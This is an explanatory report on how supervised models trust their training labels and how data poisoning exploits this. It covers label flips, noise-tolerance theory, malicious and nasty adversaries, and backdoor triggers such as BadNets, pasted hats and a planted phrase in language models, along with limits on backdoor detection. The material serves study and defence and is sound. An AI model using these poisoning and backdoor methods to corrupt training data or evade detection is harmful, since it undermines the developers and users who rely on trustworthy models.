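# Why machine learning models trust their training labels, and how attacks on training data exploit it

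## Labels, ground truth and attacks on training data

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from examples that come with answers, called labels. The examples might be photographs labeled with the names of the animals in them, or X-rays labeled with diagnoses. A training algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs reproduce the labels. Ordinary training treats every label as correct, so a person who can change the labels, or the examples they belong to, can change what the model does without touching its code. Security researchers call this data poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam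 filters followed in 2008.

### A spam filter with 1,000 examples

Suppose a company gathers 1,000 emails from its staff, and one employee marks each of them 1 for spam or 0 for wanted mail. The text of an email is an input, the 1 or 0 is its label, and the 1,000 pairs are the training set. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. In a simple filter, each word has one weight, so "prize" may raise an email's total and "invoice" may lower it. The formula then turns the total into a probability that the email is spam. The model's prediction is either that probability or the decision the company bases on it, such as blocking any email above 0.5.

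Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. A common loss for this sort of filter is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. If the label is 1, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and an output of 0.1 gives about 2.30. Changing the label to 0 for the same email raises the loss for an output of 0.9 to about 2.30. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) write x for the input, y for the label, f for the model and ℓ for the loss. Training then looks for the f with the smallest sum of ℓ(y, f(x)) over the training set, plus a penalty on complicated models. The only symbol for the answer in this sum is y, the label recorded in the training set, whether or not it is correct.

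To check whether the filter works, the company keeps back another 200 labelled emails as a test set, which it never uses for training. If the predictions match the labels on 190 of them, the accuracy is 95%. That figure is a reliable estimate of future accuracy only if the test emails resemble the mail that arrives later. Barreno and colleagues call this the stationarity assumption, and they point out that an attacker with some control over the training set or the test set can easily break it. The figure also depends on the test labels, which came from the same employee.

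### What a label stands for

The ground truth is the correct answer about the world, and a label is a stand-in for it. A label is likely to match the ground truth for a clear photograph of a cat, but less likely to for spam. Whether a message is spam presumably depends on whether the recipient wanted it, so an employee who sorts other people's mail has to guess. For example, two colleagues may receive the same newsletter when only one of them wants it.

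Labels come from many sources. Experts such as radiologists label material that requires specialist training to read, and paid annotators follow written instructions to label larger volumes. Users supply labels through ordinary activity, for instance when they press a "report spam" button. Automatic rules also assign labels. In malware detection, for example, anti-virus signatures may label files that anyone, including an attacker, can submit to a threat-intelligence platform, as Vassilev and colleagues describe. Models also label data for other models. Much of the training of language models needs no labeller, since the algorithm hides part of a text and uses the hidden part as the answer. A later stage uses preference labels, which are judgements of which of two model answers is better.

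Different sources of labels make different kinds of mistakes. A tired expert misses something, an annotator misreads the instructions, and users report newsletters as spam after forgetting that they signed up for them. A rule repeats its mistake every time its condition is met. In the label column, however, a 1 from a specialist looks the same as a 1 from an annoyed subscriber. Saying that a model trusts a label means only that it is trained as if the label were correct, with no adjustment for the reliability of the source.

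A label is a proxy when nobody has measured the thing it is supposed to represent. If the company takes its labels from the "report spam" button, each label records only whether someone clicked, so spam that staff delete without reporting stays in the data as wanted mail. A filter could predict the clicks perfectly and still be mediocre at identifying what people want to read. A hospital's past spending on a patient is a similarly imperfect measure of how ill the patient is. An audit of the click log would not reveal the problem, because the log records the clicks accurately.

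Barreno and colleagues assume in their analysis that the learner "has some way to get the true labels", and suggest sorting by hand or observing what an input does on a test system. Observing a virus on a test system comes close to measuring the ground truth, but sorting spam by hand records somebody's opinion. They make the assumption for convenience and do not rely on it everywhere. They also note that it is only *sometimes* safe to suppose that an attacker cannot choose the labels, and give carefully hand-labelled data as an example of a safe case.

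### Wrong by accident and wrong on purpose

Label noise means wrong labels that arise by accident or ambiguity. If the employee accidentally mislabels 30 of the 1,000 emails, the training set has 3% label noise. A label flip replaces an example's label with a wrong one and leaves the input unchanged. An attacker who flips 30 labels causes the same number of errors but chooses which emails are mislabeled. The attacker's budget is the number or share of training examples that the attacker may change or add.

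A data-level integrity attack, also called data poisoning, is a change to training data meant to alter what the trained model does. The attacker may flip labels, add new examples or rewrite the inputs of existing ones. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish it from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters directly.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues credit the first backdoor poisoning attack to the 2017 paper *BadNets*, which put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. Such attacks are measured by clean accuracy, the share of unmanipulated test examples that the model gets right, and attack success rate, the share of targeted test inputs on which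 it gives the output the attacker chose. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in the company's filter, with an odd phrase in the footer as the trigger. If the filter still gets 190 of the 200 ordinary test emails right, its clean accuracy is 95%, as before. If it lets through 48 of 50 spam messages that contain the phrase, the attack success rate is 96%. A test set in which the phrase never occurs cannot reveal this second rate.

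In a clean-label attack, every changed example still carries a label that a human checker would accept. NIST's definition, given by Vassilev and colleagues, is instead that the attacker can alter training examples but cannot control their labels. The two definitions usually cover the same attacks, but an anti-virus signature might give a doctored file a label that any analyst would reject. That attack would be clean-label by NIST's definition but not by the first, which is the one used from here on.

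### Two meanings of "integrity"

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines data integrity as the property that data has not been changed, destroyed or lost, either by accident or without authorization. NIST's online glossary gives nearly the same definition and applies it to data in storage, during processing and in transit. Shirey also draws a distinction that is important for labels. Data integrity concerns whether values have stayed constant. He uses "correctness integrity" for whether the values are true and "source integrity" for whether their source deserves confidence.

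If an employee mislabels a spam message as wanted and the company then computes a checksum of the file (a short code that changes when the data change), later checks will show only that the wrong label hasn't changed. Checksums and cryptographic hashes are among the main recommendations in *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued with Australian, New Zealand and British partners. These tools guard against tampering after the checksum or hash is computed. The agencies also borrow a broader definition of data integrity from the US intelligence community, which covers where the data came from and what has happened to them since. Even a full history doesn't establish on its own that the data are true, as the agencies acknowledge when they discuss content credentials, the signed records of a media file's origin and edits.

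Research on attacks against machine learning uses the word "integrity" in a different sense. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed a taxonomy of attacks, which they extended in a 2010 paper. They were concerned with classifiers that protect a system, such as spam filters and intrusion detectors. The integrity goal is to keep attackers away from the system's assets, and the availability goal is to keep them from disrupting its normal operation. The taxonomy sorts attacks along three axes, one of which is the type of violation.

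| Axis | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative: the attacker has some control over training data | Exploratory: the attacker sends inputs to a classifier and leaves its training alone |
| Security violation | Integrity: hostile inputs get through as harmless (false negatives) | Availability: the classifier rejects harmless inputs (false positives), enough of them to deny service |
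| Specificity | Targeted: one particular input | Indiscriminate: a broad class of inputs |

The axes are independent, so they yield eight classes of attack. Two of Barreno and colleagues' examples concern training data. In the first, a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends a harmless message made of the same words in another order. A filter that registers only which words occur cannot tell the two apart. If the company retrains the filter on the harmless message as wanted mail, the pitch is more likely to get through later, which makes this a causative integrity attack. In the second, a causative availability attack, the attacker sends spam padded with ordinary business vocabulary, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks legitimate mail. Because the reordered message is harmless and the padded one is spam,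 neither attack needs a false label, so attacks on training data include more than attacks on labels.

The current classification is NIST's, in the edition of March 2025. Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones, such as chatbots, and sort attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems they list these goals:

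- **Availability breakdown**, which denies other users timely and reliable access to the system's services.
- **Integrity violation**, which makes the system fail at its intended task and produce the predictions that the attacker wants.
- **Privacy compromise**, which leaks restricted information about the training data or the model.

Attackers of generative systems can have a further objective, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's use. Poisoned data can serve several of these objectives. Availability poisoning degrades a model's performance broadly. Targeted poisoning changes its output on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning changes its output on inputs that contain a trigger; both count as integrity violations. In a language model, a planted word or phrase can also unlock outputs that the developer meant to block, across many kinds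 of request.

NIST's categories resemble those of Barreno and colleagues with privacy added, but NIST distinguishes integrity from availability differently. If an attacker trains a filter to block one message from a competitor, Barreno and colleagues class this as an availability attack because the error is a false positive. It fits better under NIST's definition of integrity, because the filter makes the particular prediction that the attacker chose. Barreno and colleagues' distinction requires a hostile class and a harmless one, and they restricted their analysis to that case. NIST's distinction also works for a model with a hundred classes, or one that writes text.

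In "data-level integrity attack", "integrity" refers to the integrity of the data, as it does in information security, whatever kind of error results. An attack that makes the filter useless qualifies, and so does one that lets a single message through. The term is broader than Shirey's definition because it includes attackers who are authorized to change the data. An annotator who has the right to edit the labels and deliberately enters false ones is carrying out such an attack, and so is a spammer who only sends emails, expecting the company to train on them. This report uses "integrity violation" for the sense used by Barreno and colleagues and by NIST.

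Three questions remain: why training treats a label as true even when the rest of the data might seem to contradict it, why an attacker needs only the data, and how the damage spreads from one false label to later models and the decisions people make with them. NSA, CISA and FBI answer the second question briefly, saying that models learn their decision logic from data and that whoever manipulates the data can manipulate the logic. This does not explain how few examples may be enough or which ones. On the third question, the agencies warn that inaccurate data can compromise the model trained on it and any further model built on top of that one.

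## How training turns a label into a change in the model

### One update of the spam filter

The spam filter described earlier is a logistic regression. If x is the list of word counts in an email and w is the list of word weights, the email's total is w·x, the sum of each count times its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)), converts the total into p, the probability that the email is spam. A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a total of about 2.2 gives p = 0.9.

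The standard name for the filter's loss is cross-entropy. For a label y, it is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

To reduce the loss, the training algorithm computes its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The gradient is the product of three rates of change. The loss changes with p at the rate (p − y)/(p(1 − p)), p changes with the total at the rate p(1 − p), and the total changes with the weights at the rate x. The factor p(1 − p) cancels, leaving a gradient of (p − y)x, where p − y is called the residual. Each update multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights.

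Take a spam message to which the filter gives p = 0.9. If its label is the correct 1, the residual is −0.1. If someone has flipped the label to 0, the residual is +0.9, so the false label pulls nine times as hard, and in the opposite direction. Suppose the message contains just two words, "prize" and "claim", once each, and the learning rate is 0.5:

| Label | Residual | Change in each weight | New total | New p |
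|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | −0.1 | +0.05 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| 0 (false) | +0.9 | −0.45 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

Each weight applies to a word, so the false label also lowers the spam probability of every other email that contains "prize" or "claim". It takes about nine correctly labelled copies of the message to cancel the effect of the falsely labelled one. It would take 99 copies if the filter had started at p = 0.99.

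The gradient (p − y)x does not depend on where the label y came from, although a developer could multiply the residual, p − y, by a score for the source's reliability.

Neural networks pass the input through many layers of weighted sums and end with a probability for each class. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) show in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that the label enters the gradient only through the residual, which is the output minus the label. Suppose a network is given a photograph of a cat and assigns 0.90 to cat, 0.05 to dog and 0.05 to deer. With the label "cat", the residuals are −0.10, +0.05 and +0.05. With the label "dog", they are +0.90, −0.95 and +0.05. The false label reverses the sign of the residuals for cat and dog and leaves the residual for deer unchanged.

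A label that disagrees strongly with a model's output doesn't always change that output quickly. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) took two trained image classifiers and trained each further on a single photograph of a deer labeled "cat". One classifier had 95% test accuracy, and the other had 58% because half of its training data had noisy labels. The more accurate one took 99 steps to switch to "cat", and the less accurate one took 2. Part of the reason may be that, as in logistic regression, the residual can never exceed 1 in size, so a confident correct output, which has further to move, needs more steps.

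### Why 30 false labels in 100 give a probability of 0.7

If each label is an independent draw that comes up 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, the weights with the smallest total cross-entropy loss are also the ones that make the recorded labels most probable. This is because the probability of the whole label column is the product of the probabilities of its labels, and the negative logarithm of that product is the sum of the cross-entropy losses. Statisticians call the result the maximum likelihood fit. Maximum likelihood is a sensible way to learn about spam if the labels come from the distribution that the company wants to learn, but if they come from a different distribution, training fits that one. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) uses logistic regression to estimate the probabilities of the noisy labels, and notes that the estimate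 can be exact only if those probabilities follow the sigmoid formula.

Suppose the training set contains 100 copies of one spam message and an attacker flips 30 of the labels to 0. The loss on these copies is −70 ln p − 30 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7. There, each correct label has a residual of −0.3 and each false label has a residual of +0.7. The totals, −21 and +21, cancel, so the weights stop changing. The filter is less confident than before, but it still blocks the message because 0.7 is above the cut-off of 0.5.

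In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) study the general case, in which labels flip independently and the rate may differ between the two classes. Let s be the true probability that an email is spam, a the share of spam mislabeled 0, and b the share of wanted mail mislabeled 1. The email is then labeled 1 with probability (1 − a − b)s + b. If a and b are equal and below one half, this probability is above 0.5 exactly when s is, so a filter that fits the noisy labels perfectly makes the same decisions as one that fits the true labels.

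If the two kinds of labeling error occur at different rates, the model's decision boundary moves. Suppose the labels come from a "report spam" button, and users fail to report 30% of spam but never report legitimate email, so a = 0.3 and b = 0. An email with a 65% chance of being spam then gets a score of 0.7 × 0.65, or about 0.46, which is below the 0.5 cutoff, so the filter lets it through.

Wrong labels do more damage when they are concentrated on one kind of email than when they are scattered. Suppose 500 of the company's 1,000 emails are spam, and an attacker flips the labels on 30 of the spam emails, making 3% of all labels wrong. If the flips are scattered, the filter should give typical spam a spam probability of about 0.94 instead of 1, and no decision changes. If all 30 fall on the 40 copies of a single scam, the best fit for that scam is 10/40, or 0.25, and it reaches the inbox.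 In practice, the scam shares words with other spam, whose correct labels pull its probability back up, so the attacker might need more flips than this arithmetic suggests.

### A loss that does not take each label as correct

Trust in labels is a property of the loss, and a developer can choose another loss. Natarajan and colleagues give a way to correct almost any loss for random flips of known frequency. For yes-or-no labels that flip 20% of the time in both directions, the corrected loss for a recorded label y is

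[0.8 · loss(y) − 0.2 · loss(other label)] / 0.6.

In general, the first coefficient is 1 minus the flip rate of the other class, the second is the flip rate of class y, and the divisor is 1 minus the sum of the two rates.

The formula works because the terms for the wrong label cancel on average. For an email whose true label is 1, the recorded label is 1 with probability 0.8, and the corrected loss is then [0.8 · loss(1) − 0.2 · loss(0)]/0.6. The recorded label is 0 with probability 0.2, and the corrected loss is then [0.8 · loss(0) − 0.2 · loss(1)]/0.6. In the expected value, the loss(0) terms have coefficients −0.16 and +0.16 before the division, so they cancel. The loss(1) coefficients add up to 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.6, and dividing by 0.6 leaves loss(1), the ordinary loss on the true label.

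The correction works without identifying which labels are false. At p = 0.9, it gives a residual of about −0.43 for a recorded 1 and +1.23 for a recorded 0. The residual for a false 0 is larger than under ordinary cross-entropy, but the residual for a correct 1 is more than four times as large as before. With four correct labels for every false one, the average residual is −0.1, the same as for a correct 1 under ordinary cross-entropy.

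The formula needs the flip rate as an input. For the 100 copies with 30 flipped labels, a rate of 30% moves the best fit from 0.7 to 1, which is correct, and a rate of 20% moves it only to 0.83. If no labels were flipped and 30 of the 100 recipients wanted the message, 0.7 was already correct and the correction introduces an error. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need for these rates the bottleneck in practice. Earlier methods either assumed the rates were known or estimated them using clean labels, repeated labels or further assumptions.

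Natarajan and colleagues assumed in their theorems that the flip rates were known, but in their experiments they chose the rates that gave the best accuracy on held-back noisy data. On artificial data with a clean line between the classes, the method reached 98.5% accuracy with 40% of labels flipped. It did worse on a real set of 270 heart-disease records, scoring 83% with 20% of labels flipped and 57% with 40% flipped. Always predicting the more common class would score about 56% on those records. The method also assumes that flips are random, and Natarajan and colleagues leave flips chosen by an adversary to future work.

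Results for neural networks are also mixed. Liu and colleagues list results for a loss correction that uses a table of the rates at which labels flip from one class to another. With 40% random flips, the correction raised test accuracy from 81.9% to 83.3% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it lowered accuracy from 48.2% to 31.1%.

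### Networks can fit random labels

The best fit was 0.7 because the 100 emails were identical, so the model had to give them all the same output. When every input is different, a large enough model can learn to output the recorded label for each one, even when that label is wrong. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested this by replacing all the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones. A network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.8% on test images, no better than guessing. When trained on the original labels with the same settings, it scored 100% on the training set and 85.8% on the test images.

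Training on random labels required no retuning and took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

A perfect score on the training set is therefore no evidence that the labels are correct. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still presents the experiment as a puzzle for learning theory, because if training could reach only simple models, random labels should produce a high training error, but they don't.

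Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, replaced every training label in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a wrong one. The trained network got only 0.5% of test images right, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Because no training image was labeled with its true digit, the network learned to avoid the correct answer, which required learning quite a lot about the digits.

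### When random labels cancel out

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, reached a more cheerful result. They kept every correctly labelled example and added randomly labelled ones:

| Data | Random labels per correct one | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 70% (true class among the top five) |

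When MNIST has 100 random labels for every correct one, a digit's true label appears about 11 times in 101, and each false label about 10 times. That small surplus was enough for the models to learn the digits. For each update, the training algorithm averages the gradients from a group of examples called a batch. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the gradients of random labels point in different directions and roughly cancel within a batch, while the gradients of correct labels add up. Larger batches did improve the results in their tests.

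Most of the added examples were copies of the same images with different labels, like the 100 identical emails, so the network could not fit them all. This does not seem to explain the result, because using new images for the random labels made almost no difference in a smaller test on MNIST.

A network needs more correct labels to tolerate more noise. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. When Rolnick and colleagues steered the wrong labels toward particular classes, accuracy held up only until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one. They stress that they studied noise without an adversary, and an attacker has no reason to choose wrong labels whose effects cancel out.

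### True patterns first, wrong labels later

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tracked networks as they trained on data in which 20% to 80% of the labels were random. Accuracy on correctly labelled held-back images peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then declined as they fitted the random labels. The researchers concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorize afterwards. A network has memorized a wrong label when it outputs that label for the training example that carries it. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed memorization with little harm to learning from real labels.

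Liu and colleagues flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and trained a standard image network on them. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled images. Later, it predicted the wrong labels for most of them.

The residuals explain why the model learns the correct labels before the wrong ones. At the start, the outputs carry little information, so all examples have residuals of similar size. The correct labels have more influence on the gradient because there are more of them. As the outputs improve, the residuals of correctly labelled examples shrink toward zero while those of wrongly labelled ones grow, like the −0.1 and +0.9 in the spam filter. The wrong labels then supply most of the gradient. Liu and colleagues proved that this happens even in a linear classifier, for data in two clusters with almost as many input dimensions as examples.

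By the end of ordinary training, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.0% with 20% random label flips, 81.9% with 40%, 74.1% with 60% and 53.8% with 80%. These figures are lower than those of Rolnick and colleagues, partly because the wrong labels in this experiment replaced correct ones. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more harm than adding wrong ones.

Recent work largely confirms the pattern. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports the same sequence in language models learning addition. When trained on the mislabeled example 3012 + 2473 = 7143, the models first answered 5485, the correct sum, and only later 7143. Methods for handling noisy labels still rely on this order. For example, *ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts examples by how the model's predictions for them change during training.

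Networks do not always fit correct labels before wrong ones, though. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks on modular arithmetic, which is addition on a clock face, and used the whole training set for every update. In the first epochs, or passes through the training set, the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones, and the same happened on MNIST. Liu and Lu attribute this to the larger pull of each wrong label. Most earlier experiments used small batches, which may explain why their results differed.

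Stopping training before memorization begins can leave a model with a higher test error than it would reach with more training. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports that, on photographs of cats and dogs with a fifth of the labels randomized, the larger deep networks reached their lowest test error only after they had memorized every random label.

A model can memorize wrong labels and still learn the true pattern. The language models in *Reason to Rote* answered new sums almost perfectly and also recalled the wrong labels almost perfectly. Liu and Lu studied networks that were trained with 80% wrong labels and answered new problems poorly. When they kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each unit's weights, the networks solved almost every new problem. The weights already contained the rule, but the parts that fitted the wrong labels had interfered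 with it.

The size of the model affects which outcome is more likely. In Liu and Lu's experiments, networks too small to memorize often gave the true answer even for examples with wrong labels. Their confidence roughly matched the share of correct labels, much as the spam filter settled at 0.7. Limiting what training can change may have a similar effect in large models. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that language models usually withstand 20–60% label noise better when training adjusts only a small set of weights rather than all of them.

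Li, Fan and colleagues found in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) that a model with enough capacity to memorize its training labels ends up with small residuals on both correct and wrong labels, so the wrong labels look right when compared with the model's predictions.

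## Why the data alone cannot show which labels are false

An algorithm more sophisticated than ordinary training might compare the labels with one another and discount those that do not fit. Learning theorists have worked out the limits of this approach for any algorithm, even with unlimited data and computing time. Those limits depend mainly on how the false labels came about.

### Random flips, up to one half

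*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) covers the mildest case, using the example of a customs official learning to recognize smugglers by sight. During training, officers search every traveler and label each one by the result. Occasionally they miss a stash or blame an innocent traveler for someone else's. Each label is wrong with the same probability r, independently of the other labels and of who the traveler is. The official has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

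A rule with true error d disagrees with a label when exactly one of them is wrong. The rule alone is wrong with probability d(1 − r) and the label alone with probability (1 − d)r, which add up to r + (1 − 2r)d. As long as r is below one half, a rule with a smaller true error therefore disagrees with fewer of the noisy labels on average. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a formula for how many examples are enough for this method. The last column below applies it to a choice among 1,000 rules, where the official wants 95% confidence that the error is under 10%.

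| Flip rate r | Disagreements, correct rule | Disagreements, rule with 10% error | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 26% | 5,900 |
| 40% | 40% | 42% | 53,000 |
| 49% | 49% | 49.2% | 5.3 million |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | no number |

With perfect labels, about 100 examples would be enough. When half the labels are wrong, each label is a fair coin flip and carries no information about the traveler. When more than half are wrong, the labels are informative again but point to the opposite rule. If the labels follow some rule 70% of the time, then either the rule is correct and 30% of the labels are wrong, or its opposite is correct and 70% are wrong. The data fit both explanations equally well. Assuming that the error rate r is below one half rules out the second.

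Given that assumption, the official doesn't need to know r. The correct rule disagrees with a share r of the labels, and no rule is expected to disagree with fewer, so the lowest disagreement rate on the list is an estimate of r. The false labels are the ones that contradict the correct rule, so in this setting the official can identify them from the data.

The method needs statistics over many examples because a single label may be false. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* describes a standard algorithm that instead relies on individual examples. It starts with a long list of required conditions and removes any condition that a positive example fails to meet, so one example mislabeled as positive can permanently remove a correct condition.

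It also matters that the flip rate is the same for every input, because wrong labels do more damage when they are concentrated on one kind of input, as with the scam email that had 30 of its 40 labels flipped. In a counterexample by Angluin and Laird, 60% of the labels are wrong on a tenth of the inputs and 48% are wrong on the rest. The rule that disagrees with the fewest labels then gets that tenth wrong, and more data makes choosing that wrong rule more certain.

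### An attacker who supplies some of the examples

In 1985 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a harsher model, called malicious noise, in which an adversary chooses the errors. Each example is genuine with probability 1 − m. With probability m, the adversary supplies any input with any label, knowing the correct rule and everything the learner has done so far. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988, full version 1993), Kearns and Li found the limit on the m that any learning algorithm can tolerate.

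The spam filter can illustrate their proof. Suppose the company is choosing between two rules that differ only on newsletters, which one rule treats as spam and the other as wanted. Newsletters are 10% of the mail. The company collects 1,000 correctly labeled genuine emails, including 100 newsletters, and an attacker adds 100 more newsletters with the opposite label.

| Examples | If newsletters are spam | If newsletters are wanted |
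|---|---|---|
| Other mail, correct labels | 900 | 900 |
| Newsletters labeled spam | 100 (genuine) | 100 (attacker's) |
| Newsletters labeled wanted | 100 (attacker's) | 100 (genuine) |

The words in brackets are not part of the training set. Without them the two columns are identical, so any algorithm treats the two cases alike. Whichever rule it learns will misclassify every newsletter in one of the two cases, an error rate of 10%. The attacker needed 100 of the 1,100 examples, or 9.1%.

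In general, let e be the share of genuine inputs on which the two rules disagree. Correctly labelled examples from that region make up (1 − m)e of the training set, and the attacker's falsely labelled ones make up m. The two are equal when m = (1 − m)e, which gives

m = e/(1 + e).

For e = 0.10, this share is 0.10/1.10, or 9.1%, and for e = 0.01 it is 0.99%. At or above that share, no algorithm can guarantee an error below e. An attacker who controls more than this can preserve the tie by submitting correct examples with the surplus. In the proof, the disputed region is a single input, so the attacker's examples copy genuine ones exactly and can't be told apart from them by their wording.

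More data of the same kind doesn't help, because 11,000 emails would contain 1,000 newsletters with each label. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* adds that learning already takes many examples just below the limit. Near the limit, halving the remaining gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

When 40% of labels are flipped at random, an algorithm can still reach 99% accuracy if it has enough examples, but an attacker who supplies 1% of the examples can prevent that accuracy. This is a worst case, which requires two rules that both look plausible beforehand and that differ on a region of the right size. Kearns and Li also show that picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples keeps the error below e if the attacker supplies less than e/4 of the examples, which is 2.5% for an error of 10%.

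A learner can also hedge, which reduces the damage without identifying which labels are false. If the filter blocks each newsletter with probability one half, it gets half of them wrong in either case, so its error is 5% instead of a possible 10%. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that this halving is achievable in general with a reasonable number of examples, and that no algorithm can guarantee a larger reduction.

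### An attacker who can change only labels

The 9.1% attacker invents inputs as well as labels. If the attacker can change only labels, the result depends on who chooses which ones.

Suppose an attacker can change only a random 9.1% of the labels. If about 110 of 1,100 genuine emails are newsletters, the attacker can change the labels on about 10 of them. The other 100 stay correct, so most of the newsletter labels still support the right rule. To create a tie, the attacker would need access to half of all the labels. Diochnos shows that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels takes no more examples against this attacker than against random flips at the same rate.

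Finding that rule quickly is a separate problem. *Classification Under Misspecification* (2020) points out that algorithms that work when every label is equally likely to be flipped can fail when an attacker leaves some labels alone, even though fewer labels are then wrong. In a nearly equivalent model, Massart noise, the flip rate can vary between inputs, up to a limit below one half. According to *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (2021), versions of this model date from the 1980s, but nobody had a fast algorithm that handled it for every distribution of inputs until shortly before 2021.

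An attacker who can choose which labels to flip does far better. Of the 1,000 emails, 100 are newsletters, and flipping the labels on 50 of them creates the tie. The attacker therefore controls 5% of the data, compared with 9.1% for one who adds examples. Blanc explains that, in general, an attacker who flips a chosen share m of the labels can force an error of 2m on any learner that outputs a fixed rule. Hedging reduces this error to m.

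### Malicious and "nasty" noise

*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) combined the two powers in a "nasty" adversary, which looks at the whole training set, chooses which examples to corrupt and replaces them with anything. A spammer who sends mail to the company is closer to the malicious model, since the genuine examples stay in the data, while an insider who can edit the stored file is closer to the nasty one.

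*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of noise for algorithms that run in a reasonable time. If the algorithm has to work for every possible distribution of inputs, the two are essentially equivalent, in that a task learnable with a given share of malicious noise is also learnable with the same share of nasty noise. The error can still be larger under nasty noise. Blanc's later paper puts it at roughly t(1 − m) + m, where t is the error under malicious noise and m is the share of noise, and shows that this increase is unavoidable. With m = 5%, the best error for a fixed rule rises from 5.3% to 10%.

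However, Blanc and colleagues proved, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that the gap can be arbitrarily large when the developer knows the distribution of inputs and uses an algorithm designed for it. They constructed an artificial task in which the learner has to recover a secret key from the labels. A malicious adversary who wants to hide one bit of the key can add a copy of the example with the opposite label, but the original remains, so the learner can detect from the contradiction that someone has tampered with that bit. A nasty adversary replaces the original, leaving a false bit that nothing in the data contradicts.

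Some algorithms discard this clue by ignoring contradictory pairs, which are copies of the same example with opposite labels. A malicious adversary can then flip a label by adding two false copies, one to cancel the original and one to take its place. A nasty adversary needs only one replacement to do the same. Blanc and colleagues found that the shares of malicious and nasty noise that these algorithms can tolerate differ by a factor of at most about two.

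If the correct label depends only on the input, two identical emails with opposite labels prove that one label is false, but they don't show which one.

### Hats, tennis balls and backdoors

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that triggers, like false labels, can be impossible to pick out. They generated pictures of hats and pasted them onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, leaving the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a photograph of something else then pushed the trained model toward the answer "cat".

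A training set with cats in hats could come from an attacker who pastes the hats on or from owners who like to photograph their cats in hats. The labels are correct either way, and the model would learn the same association between hats and cats. The hats in Khaddaj and colleagues' images look only somewhat realistic, but the researchers suggest that careful editing or an image generator could make the pictures pass as unmodified.

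An attacker may not need to change the training data to exploit a backdoor. A model trained on the ordinary ImageNet dataset can label a picture "tennis ball" when a ball is added to it. Antlers have a similar effect for deer in CIFAR-10. By most definitions these are backdoors, because a small addition to the input controls the output, but nobody planted them. A detector that looks only for this behavior therefore cannot distinguish them from backdoors planted by an attacker.

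Khaddaj and colleagues support this argument with examples, not a general proof. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a general theorem in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They treat detection as a statistical test and show that no test works against every possible adversary unless the data can take only a very small number of values. They stress that detection can still work in particular situations, but that any detector that works must rely on some assumption about the adversary, stated or not.

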